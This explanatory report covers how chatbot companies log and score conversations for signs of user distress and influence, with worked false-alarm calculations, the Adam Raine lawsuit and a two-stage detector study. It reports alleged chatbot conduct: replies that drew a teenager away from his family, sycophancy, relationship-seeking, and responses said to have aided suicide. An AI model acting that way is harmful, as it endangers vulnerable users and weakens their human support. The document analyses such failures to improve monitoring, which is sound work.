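# Monitoring deployed chatbots for early signs of harm: signals, logs and audits

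## What is recorded, and what counts as early

Companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude store much of what people type and what the chatbot answers, and they use software to search the text for problems. These include requests that break the rules, such as asking for help with a weapon, and harms that break no rule, such as a person growing more desperate over weeks of late-night conversation or relying on a chatbot for company at the expense of friends. The question is whether a company's records can reveal such harms before anyone has broken a rule, and whether outsiders could check the company's claim to have noticed them.

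Behavioural instrumentation means recording and scoring what users and a deployed AI system say and do, to measure patterns in their behaviour. A signal is a measured feature that people take as evidence of risk. Distress signals, such as talk of suicide or signs of psychosis, suggest that a user may be in crisis. Influence signals suggest that the system may be shaping what the user believes, values, chooses or feels attached to.

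OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines how the company monitors ChatGPT. It uses classifiers, which are models that give a message or conversation a label or score, alongside blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. A score above a set threshold produces a flag. Trained staff read the flagged material in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, suggests the user may carry out violence, needs a closer look, or can be dropped. OpenAI bans some accounts, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. Escalation means passing a case to a reviewer, a relative, the police or a safer model.

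### One row of a log

An outsider can check very little of this unless the company records it as it happens. The record below is an invented example for one chat turn, meaning a user message and the reply to it.

| Field | Invented value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-03-14, 02:17:09 UTC | Fixes the order of events: did the score come before the harm or after it? |
| Account | u-7f3a91 | Links one person's turns under a pseudonym, without the name |
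| Conversation and turn | c-0482, turn 61 | Places the message within the conversation |
| Model version | chat-model 4.2 | Ties the reply to the model that produced it |
| System prompt version | sp-118 | Identifies the standing instructions that the company gave the model |
| Classifier and version | distress-text 3.1 | Identifies the scoring model, since two versions may score the same text differently |
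| Score | 0.62 | The classifier's output for this turn |
| Threshold | 0.80 | The score above which the system raises a flag |
| Action taken | none | Records what the company did, including nothing |

The score was below the threshold, so the system didn't flag the turn and no reviewer saw it. The row is still valuable for early warning. The same account may have scored 0.20 an hour earlier and 0.45 at turn 40, and that rise is more informative than any single score. A company that stores scores only for flagged turns loses the record of the rise. If it stores the score without the threshold, nobody can work out later whether the company had raised the threshold from 0.60 the week before.

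An audit-ready log is a record that is complete, protected and documented well enough for an independent person to check claims against it. One complete row is not enough, because an auditor cannot tell from it whether other rows have been removed.

Company policy determines how long records are kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers the consumer versions of Claude, says that if automated systems flag a chat as violating the rules for users, the company keeps its text for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, Anthropic removes it from back-end storage within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, disputes and combating violations. The page gives no separate period for scores on unflagged chats. Its explicit commitment to keep scores therefore covers only suspected rule-breaking, which is a problem for anyone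 studying harm in chats that don't appear to break the rules.

### Four levels of signal

A signal can sit in one message. "I don't want to be here tomorrow" needs no history to be worrying.

Other signals appear only across a whole conversation. A question about medicine doses looks ordinary until one reads the forty turns before it. OpenAI makes this argument in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes training ChatGPT to interpret later requests in light of earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

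The same announcement also covers a third level, the account over time. A separate model writes short factual notes on earlier conversations, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where a serious safety concern makes them relevant. Enforcement can also work at this level. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, drawing on Reuters, reported in October 2026 (*OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*) that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI might temporarily suspend an account after several such conversations.

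OpenAI's evidence that the added context helps comes from its own tests, on conversations designed to resemble high-risk ones. Safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. Across separate conversations, with the model that was then ChatGPT's default, the gains were 39% and 52% respectively. These tests measured how the model replied, not how many troubled users the system would identify in real traffic or how many untroubled ones it would treat with suspicion.

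Signs of harm can appear across the whole service even when no single conversation or account looks odd. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, give the example of outputs with the same argumentative flow and the same call to action appearing across unrelated prompts and sessions. Another example would be a model update that makes every reply slightly more flattering. An analyst would see average flattery rise and could use the model version field to match the rise to the update. Skumanich and Kim deliberately avoid persistent identification of users, which protects privacy but means that their framework could reveal a drift toward dependence without showing which users are affected. The framework is a conceptual proposal, and they did not test it on data.

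### Which rule, and before what?

Companies have two kinds of policy, and "policy violation" can mean a breach of either. A usage policy governs users. OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, for instance, forbid using its services for threats, harassment, or the promotion or facilitation of suicide. A behaviour policy governs the system's replies. For OpenAI this is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. A user who asks for help planning an attack breaches the usage policy even if the model refuses, while a model that tells a user a comforting falsehood may breach the behaviour policy even though the user has done nothing wrong.

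Companies can test for breaches by the system as well as by users. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. But a person who confides that they feel suicidal has broken no rule under the wording above, and a monitor built only to catch violations is not designed to flag the conversation.

"Early" then has three possible meanings, depending on what the warning comes before.

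- **Harm without a violation.** A lonely user talks to a chatbot every night, enjoys it less each week and stops ringing friends, and neither the user nor the system has broken a rule.
- **A signal before a violation.** A user writes on Monday of hating a former colleague, in terms that no rule forbids, and on Thursday asks for help in hurting him.
- **A violation before harm in the world.** A reviewer finds a user planning an attack and bans the account while the attack is still a plan.

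Pre-violation monitoring covers harm that involves no violation and signals that appear before one. Catching an attack at the planning stage may save lives, but it is ordinary enforcement done in time, because the planning already breaks the rules. It doesn't show whether the company could have detected the risk earlier, when every message was still within the rules.

The three meanings also require different evidence. To show that a signal preceded a violation, a company needs stored scores from before the violation, including low ones, and it needs to know how often the same signal appeared with no violation afterward. When harm involves no violation, the log has no later violation to count as the outcome, so someone has to find out how the user fared. To claim that it caught a violation before harm occurred, a company has to judge what the user would have gone on to do.

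### How often a flag is wrong

Four numbers describe how well a classifier sorts people. Suppose one screens 1,000 users, of whom 20 are in crisis.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not in crisis | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition (20 in 1,000, or 2%). Sensitivity, which engineers also call recall, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (931 of 980, or 95%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases (16 of 65, or about 25%).

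A classifier that correctly clears 95% of untroubled users still produces three false alarms for every true one, because the untroubled group is 49 times larger. The ratio gets worse when the condition is rarer, even with the same classifier, as happens on services with hundreds of millions of users. Lowering the threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. A threshold of 0.60 would have caught the invented turn at 02:17, but it would also have flagged many people who were only tired.

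Companies seldom describe their tools in enough detail for a reader to fill in such a table. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) gives some of the figures for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI developed with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation. In early testing it flagged 48% fewer images but detected the same number of abusive ones. If 100 flags became 52 and the number of correct flags stayed the same, positive predictive value nearly doubled while sensitivity held steady. This fits the statement that a flagged image was now twice as likely to be abusive. The figures don't include how many abusive images the classifier missed.

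Distress is harder to score in this way than images, which a trained reviewer can usually classify by looking at them. A transcript contains what a person chose to type, and someone who writes about death late at night may be in danger or may be drafting a novel. Without a reliable record of who was in crisis, nobody can fill in the table's rows, so sensitivity can only be guessed.

### What practitioners report

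The lack of a record of true cases is a familiar complaint. Rao, Keller and colleagues make it in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 attendees from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

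The report divides monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently. Security monitoring looks for vulnerabilities to attack and misuse. Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines, and in the report it includes tracking terms-of-service violations. Human-factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers wide downstream effects, with human flourishing as the stated aim. Signals of distress and influence belong mostly under human factors, where attendees asked how to monitor sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe, and how to document changes in people as they use these systems.

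Rao and colleagues found a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for methods and tools in all six categories. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are plentiful. The same concern applies to chat logs, which record a lot of what users type but almost nothing about how they are doing. Better data would mean following people for longer and in more detail, and attendees also worried about how to review logs without invading privacy.

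Rao and colleagues suggest that human-factors monitoring may be relatively underexplored, because it drew a wider range of challenges than the other categories and made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. This is suggestive at most, since the number of remarks on a topic depends on who attended. The report is good evidence that people in the field lack agreed methods. Because Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views and tested no monitor, it provides no evidence on whether a given distress classifier works.

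### Other ways to measure influence

Logs are one of several tools for studying how chatbots affect people. In her talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), Anna Gausen of the UK government's AI Security Institute defines influence as an AI system convincing a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. She lists five ways to study it, roughly in order of complexity and cost.

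Refusal tests, in which researchers ask the model to manipulate someone and count how often it declines, need the fewest resources. Automated conversations with a simulated user come next, and let researchers see influence emerge over many turns. In red teaming, experts try by hand to draw out bad behaviour. Monitoring usage data, the subject here, means analysing chat logs from the deployed service. The most demanding method is the randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign real people to different versions of a system and compare what happens to them.

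According to Gausen, refusal tests and simulated users are the most common methods, because a team can run them regularly. They measure only the model's behaviour, but how much an argument persuades someone also depends on the person, their existing views, the length of the conversation and the setting. For effects on people, she regards randomised trials as the gold standard. Her definition of influence helps explain why, since it includes the phrase "otherwise wouldn't have", which implies a comparison with a conversation that never took place. A log can show that a user came round to the chatbot's view over 60 turns, but not whether the user would have done so without the chatbot.

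University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes a trial on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants in the UK and 91,000 dialogues. But trials run for a fixed period on people who agreed to take part, and a company cannot use them to find out how last night's model update affected its own users.

The two methods can inform each other, as a companionship trial that Gausen described suggests. Her colleagues followed 3,500 people for a month as they talked to models with different degrees of relationship-seeking, the tendency to encourage users to treat the system as a social partner. People sought more of the AI's company even as they enjoyed it less. They grew most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking models, so a classifier that flagged only the most effusive replies could miss those that create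 the most attachment. Emotional conversations improved mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. A company could see the rising use in its log's time and account fields, but it would learn of the falling enjoyment only if someone asked users.

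## The Adam Raine lawsuit: 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for homework and later as a confidant. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. A large part of their case concerns what OpenAI's monitoring detected while he was alive.

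The figures come from the *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025), which the parents' lawyers wrote and no court has yet tested. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image for the probability that it contained self-harm, violence, sexual content and so on. The software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Adam's time on ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours in March. ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps details from earlier chats, allegedly held his age and his description of the service as his "primary lifeline". The lawyers say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with him.

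A score of 90% means fairly high confidence that a message contains self-harm content, not a 90% chance that the writer will come to harm. An essay on suicide prevention might score as high as a plea for help. The lawyers cite OpenAI's claim, in its documentation, that its Moderation API, a scoring tool for software developers, is up to 99.8% accurate on such content. That figure also measures how well the tool classifies text, not how well it identifies people in danger.

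Over half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less, so the threshold for a flag must have been lower than that, but the complaint doesn't give it. It is also unclear when the scores were computed. The lawyers present them as what OpenAI's own systems recorded, but their account would also fit someone running the family's copy of the chats through the Moderation API after Adam's death. The timing matters because only scores stored when the chats took place would show what the company could have seen, while later scores would just show what the tool can detect.

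### One message at a time, or a running count

Under message-level scoring, the software flags and acts on any message that scores above a threshold. It doesn't take earlier messages into account, so it treats the last flagged message the same way as the first. By the complaint's numbers, it would have flagged 23 messages over about seven months with a threshold of 90%, or 181 with a threshold of 50%.

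A cumulative rule counts an account's flags over the past seven days. When the count reaches a second threshold, such as ten, the software raises an alarm about the account, regardless of how the latest message scored. With a threshold of ten, the rule would have raised an alarm in April, when there were more than 20 flags a week, but not in December, when there were two or three.

If the weekly count climbed evenly from the start of December, it passed ten around the end of January, which would have given about ten weeks' warning before Adam died. A sudden jump in March would have left far less time. The complaint has no week-by-week figures, but its total of 377 flags is hard to reconcile with an even climb to 20 a week, which would yield only about 210. Perhaps the later weeks ran far above 20, or the total includes ChatGPT's own messages as well as Adam's.

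The two rules differ most clearly in how they would have handled the last photograph that Adam uploaded, hours before his death. The lawyers say that it showed his preparations and that the Moderation API scored it at 0% for self-harm. A system that judged each item alone would have had no reason to act on the photograph, but under a running count the account would already have been over the limit, regardless of the photograph's score.

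Counting flags picks out heavy users more readily than light users in the same state of mind, because people who write more collect more flags. The lawyers allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "chats" here means messages, the two grew by roughly the same factor, and the share of his messages that drew a flag may hardly have changed. A rule based on that share might therefore have missed him, although one based on the count would have caught him.

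Neither rule would necessarily detect the chatbot's effect on Adam's other relationships. In one exchange that the lawyers quote, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything. That reply is an influence signal, which a classifier trained to detect self-harm content would not be expected to score highly.

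The lawyers also allege that OpenAI could analyse patterns across whole chat sessions, and that this "would have revealed textbook warning signs" in Adam's case. The wording suggests they believe nobody ran this analysis on his account. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries, which carry notes on earlier conversations into later ones. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that these notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes shape the model's next reply, while a running count of flagged messages would bring the account to somebody's attention.

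### No rule to enforce

An alert is only useful if somebody can act on it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a ban on "promotion of suicide", but a boy who writes that life seems meaningless hasn't broken that rule. The usual penalties don't fit either, because banning the account would cut him off from a service he had called his lifeline and wouldn't put anyone else in touch with him.

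OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) reflects the same gap. The company described human review only for users planning to harm others. To respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The safeguards it described for self-harm operated inside the chat. ChatGPT would respond with sympathy and point to a helpline, and classifiers would block replies that went against its safety training.

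The lawyers point out that ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of a copyrighted book, so OpenAI evidently could stop an exchange when it wanted to. The comparison is fair as to the company's technical ability. But a request for a book breaks the rule by itself, so the software can detect it without any information about the user or their earlier messages.

In court, OpenAI has read its usage policy more broadly. In a filing quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company contends that the policy prohibits using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". It also argued that Adam wasn't supposed to use the service without a parent's permission, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, which drew on NBC News. On this reading, Adam did break the rules, and some of the 377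 flags marked violations.

According to the lawyers, Adam confided his loneliness and suicidal thoughts in late autumn 2024, and discussion of methods began in January 2025. On that timeline, December's two or three flags a week came before the clearest breaches, although the complaint doesn't identify which messages were flagged. OpenAI's broad reading also complicates its own defence. If using ChatGPT for self-harm was a violation, the company had a rule to enforce and, assuming it stored the scores, months of flags that pointed to a breach.

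### Changes to the behaviour policy

The lawyers put much of the blame on OpenAI's instructions to its model, and they describe three versions. Under guidelines from July 2022, the assistant was to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including self-harm content, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". OpenAI replaced these guidelines with the Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Under the Model Spec, the model was to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and it "should not change or quit the conversation". In the version of 12 February 2025, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered them under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations, where the model was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

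The lawyers argue that OpenAI gave up a clear rule in order to keep people talking. They also say the new instructions contradicted each other, because the model had to stay in the conversation but avoid reinforcing what the user said.

The policy texts support only part of this. The 2022 guidelines defined self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. The lawyers interpret that as a ban on any talk of suicidal feelings, which stretches the wording somewhat. OpenAI also says it began training models in early 2023 to respond with supportive language while withholding instructions, so in practice the models may have stopped flatly refusing well before May 2024.

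The February 2025 version still did not permit the model to help with self-harm. At most, OpenAI dropped a ban on discussing the topic. The lawyers themselves quote the version's statement that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not encourage self-harm" as a separate heading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses self-harm instructions as an example of the damage a model could do by simply obeying a user, and it does not require obedience in categories that need "refusal or extra caution".

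The lawyers also link the February change to the surge in Adam's use, but their timeline has conversations about methods beginning in January. One user's history is not enough to tell how much of the surge came from the new instructions and how much from a crisis that was already getting worse.

The change affects monitoring. When the policy requires the model to stay in the conversation, a four-hour exchange about suicide can comply from start to finish, so a check for policy breaches would not flag its length. Replies that gave practical help with suicide would still be violations by the system, not the user, and the complaint quotes several that appear to have done so.

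### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). Its lawyers said the chatbot had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. They also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it, and that he had asked people around him for help and got no response. The complaint supports the claim that his suicidal thoughts began earlier, since it quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to act.

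The more than 100 referrals support both sides. They suggest that ChatGPT did not simply ignore him, but also that it repeatedly detected something that called for a referral, which strengthens the claim that the warning signs could have been counted. The earlier referrals had evidently not been enough, since ChatGPT kept making more.

The lawyers count six times as many mentions of suicide from ChatGPT (1,275) as from Adam (213). ChatGPT's total should also be read with care, because it would presumably include any message giving the number of a suicide helpline.

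Outsiders cannot yet check either side's count against the full record. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted selected portions of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in a December update that the family wanted only part of the transcripts sealed and that the company would follow the court's decision.

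OpenAI had already conceded two weaknesses in its statement of 26 August, the day the parents sued. The first was that safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A model that pointed to a helpline at the first mention of suicide might, many messages later, give an answer that went against its safeguards. The second was that some content the system should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. OpenAI said it was adjusting its thresholds. If Adam's last photograph did score 0%, as reported, no change to the threshold would have caught it.

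The lawyers cite test results from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 that are consistent with the first admission. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt and recorded a single answer, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The second test necessarily used different material, so length may not account for the whole drop. Still, a company that relied only on the first test would not have seen the problem.

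### Where the case stands

In January 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy ordered the coordination of a group of California cases against OpenAI, including Raine (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12.

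In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Judge Ethan P. Schulman then approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court. These steps settle how the lawyers will run the cases without deciding whether the allegations are true, and Raine appears to have no trial date yet.

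### A case chosen by its outcome

Adam's record alone is not enough to establish whether a rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 predicts a death. It became public because he died, and it doesn't show how many other users had the same rise and survived. If 20 accounts showed that rise in a year and ten of those users died, it would be an extraordinarily good warning. If 20,000 accounts showed it and the same ten people died, 1,999 of every 2,000 alarms would concern someone who survived. Adam's chats would be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires data from the whole service. Many of the survivors might still be in serious distress and glad of help, so an alarm could be useful even if the user would have survived without it.

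More lawsuits won't answer this either, because families and users sue after something has gone wrong. The suits also leave out people who died without any rise in flags, so they cannot show how many deaths the rule would miss. Anyone who reads the complaint and then sets the alarm at ten flags per week has picked a number that is bound to work on this case.

A fair test would track how users fared over the following months, covering every account that crossed a limit set in advance and a sample of accounts that did not. Researchers could not learn these outcomes from the logs alone, because a user who stops writing may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot.

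## OpenAI's distress figures: how many alarms would be false

Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages came from one account. Judging an alarm also requires figures for everyone else on the service. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimates how many users show signs of distress in a given week and how many messages contain such signs.

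| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The head counts are based on the 800 million weekly users cited in Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025). Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three groups together would count them more than once.

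The two suicide rates measure different things. The user rate covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the message rate also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Someone who only hints at such thoughts would count toward the message rate but not the user rate.

### What the categories cover

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and good and bad replies. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signs such as isolated delusions. Depression has no category of its own because OpenAI thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms the user's relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions.

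More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the wider project, and much of their work was writing ideal answers and rating the ones ChatGPT gave. When several of them rated the same reply, they agreed on whether it was desirable 71–77% of the time. Two people rating at random would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. OpenAI published no figure for how often the experts agreed about which users were in distress, so it is hard to know how consistently they would sort real users into the three groups.

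OpenAI warned that when a condition is this rare, a small change in how it is measured can change the estimate a lot. It also said that the rates might change substantially and that later figures might not be comparable with these.

The rates are now a year old, but people still rely on them. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million but included no new distress rates. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the old 0.15% by 900 million and got 1.35 million people a week. The rise from 1.2 million comes entirely from the growth in users, so it isn't evidence that suicidal talk has become more or less common among them.

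### Seven false alarms for every true one

The calculation below, for a hypothetical alarm for the suicide category, is illustrative because OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers. It assumes 800 million users, a true rate of 0.15% and a classifier that catches 90% of true cases.

| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 1,080,000 | 1,080,000 |
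| False flags | 7,988,000 | 798,800 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 57% |
| Weekly review time, at five minutes a flag | 756,000 hours | 157,000 hours |

At 99% specificity, OpenAI would need almost 19,000 people working 40-hour weeks to review the flags, and they would spend most of that time on users who were not suicidal. If the error rate for these users fell from 1% to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,900 reviewers. Raising the sensitivity would not reduce the number of false alarms.

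Even a classifier that rarely misjudges a single message could wrongly flag 1% of users in a week, because its errors add up. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a single flagged message is enough to flag the user. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of being falsely flagged, rising to nearly 10% for someone who sends 1,000. A specificity of 99.99% for messages can therefore mean 99% or lower for users, and the heaviest users are the most likely to be falsely flagged.

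OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations.

### Correcting the base rate

The calculation treated 0.15% as the true share of users showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI estimated that share from conversations, using some form of automated detection, so the figure may contain the same errors that the calculation was meant to measure.

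If 0.15% is a raw count of flagged users, it consists of the true cases that the classifier caught plus the untroubled users whom it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed rate of 0.15%, a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimated true rate is 0.0005 divided by 0.899, or about 0.056%. That would be roughly 445,000 people instead of 1.2 million. Two-thirds of the alarms would be false, so the positive predictive value would be 33%, compared with 57% in the table.

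The estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.85%, false positives alone would account for the whole 0.15%, and the true rate would be zero. At 99.99%, the true rate would be 0.156%, slightly above the observed rate, because the classifier would miss more true cases than it falsely flagged. If a classifier with that specificity caught only half of the true cases, the true rate would be 0.28%. At 99%, the formula gives a negative number. Such a classifier could not have produced the estimate, because it would have flagged about 1% of users even if none of them were suicidal.

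The psychosis and mania figure leaves even less room for error, because a raw count of 0.07% requires a specificity of at least 99.93%.

OpenAI may have corrected for such errors before publishing, or had people check a sample. It hasn't said which method it used, so an outsider can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% figure to US users of all the main generative AI platforms, then combines it with OpenAI's ratio of desired to undesired replies to estimate how many conversations go badly each month. The analysis explicitly assumes that users of other platforms behave like ChatGPT's. According to the paper, ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025, so more of the estimate now depends on that assumption. If the true rate were 0.056%, an estimate made this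 way would be 2.7 times too high.

### Checking each flag twice

A common way to reduce false alarms is to run two models in a row. The first flags anything that might be a case, and a slower, more thorough one checks only those flags. In the illustrative example with 99% specificity, suppose the second model keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 90% of the false ones. That leaves 972,000 true flags and about 799,000 false ones, which raises the positive predictive value from 12% to 55%. But missed cases also rise, from 120,000 to 228,000. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, and both could easily misclassify a short story with a suicidal narrator.

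Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot, has a detector of this kind, described in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). The first model uses embeddings, numerical representations that place texts of similar meaning close together, and the developers tuned it to miss as little as possible. A large language model then checks its flags. If it confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. Separately, the developers trained the model that writes Ash's replies to recognise risk and offer a helpline.

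The researchers tested these safeguards on 20,000 real conversations, drawn at random from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They used another language model, which they call the judge, to check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the detector had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
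|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, the detector had also flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Left for psychologists to read | 276 | 68 |
| Real cases among those | 45 | 35 |
| Real cases where Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, 84% of the conversations the psychologists read were false alarms. They could not sustain that volume, so the researchers made the judge's threshold stricter for December, and the share of false alarms fell to about half. A company with 20,000 conversations to check ran into the same limit as the hypothetical company with 800 million users.

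The detector missed 80 real cases in all. Both the detector and the judge flagged another 456 conversations, but the psychologists didn't review these, so it is unknown how many were real. If all 456 were, the detector caught 85% of the known cases. Any false alarms among them would lower that share.

In 77 of the 80 cases the detector missed, Ash's own reply included crisis resources. One user had told Ash about a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the detector didn't flag the messages, but the chat model recognised the code and offered help. A second safeguard is most useful when it uses different information from the first, as the chat model did here. The three conversations without crisis resources all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

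The researchers also had clinicians label 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the judge's or the detector's results. The clinicians found six real cases (1.0%). At the stricter threshold, the judge flagged those six and five others, 11 in all (1.8%). Using the judge's raw count as a prevalence estimate would have nearly doubled the true rate. This kind of sample provides the sensitivity and specificity needed for the correction formula, but with only six real cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

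The judge's specificity was 99.2% and its positive predictive value 55%. On a service where only 0.15% of conversations contained such material, the same judge would have a positive predictive value of about 15%. Ash's users come to talk about their mental health, so such material is much more common in their conversations than in those on a general chatbot. Performance figures from a specialised app will therefore be too high for a general chatbot.

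The psychologists agreed on 97% of their labels, compared with 71–77% among OpenAI's clinicians. Deciding whether a conversation mentions self-harm is probably easier than deciding whether a reply to it was good. The high agreement suggests that it may be possible to keep a reliable record of true cases. However, four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the users had volunteered their data, and outsiders can't inspect the transcripts.

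### What people say and what they go on to do

The Ash psychologists only had to label what a conversation contained, which is much easier than predicting what the user would do next. Someone who writes down a suicide plan and never acts on it counts as a true case under OpenAI's definition but a false alarm for a system meant to predict deaths.

*Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* puts the US suicide rate at 13.9 per 100,000 people in 2019. If that rate applied to 800 million ChatGPT users, roughly 2,100 would die by suicide each week. Even if all of them were among the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's category, only about one in 560 people in that category would die that week.

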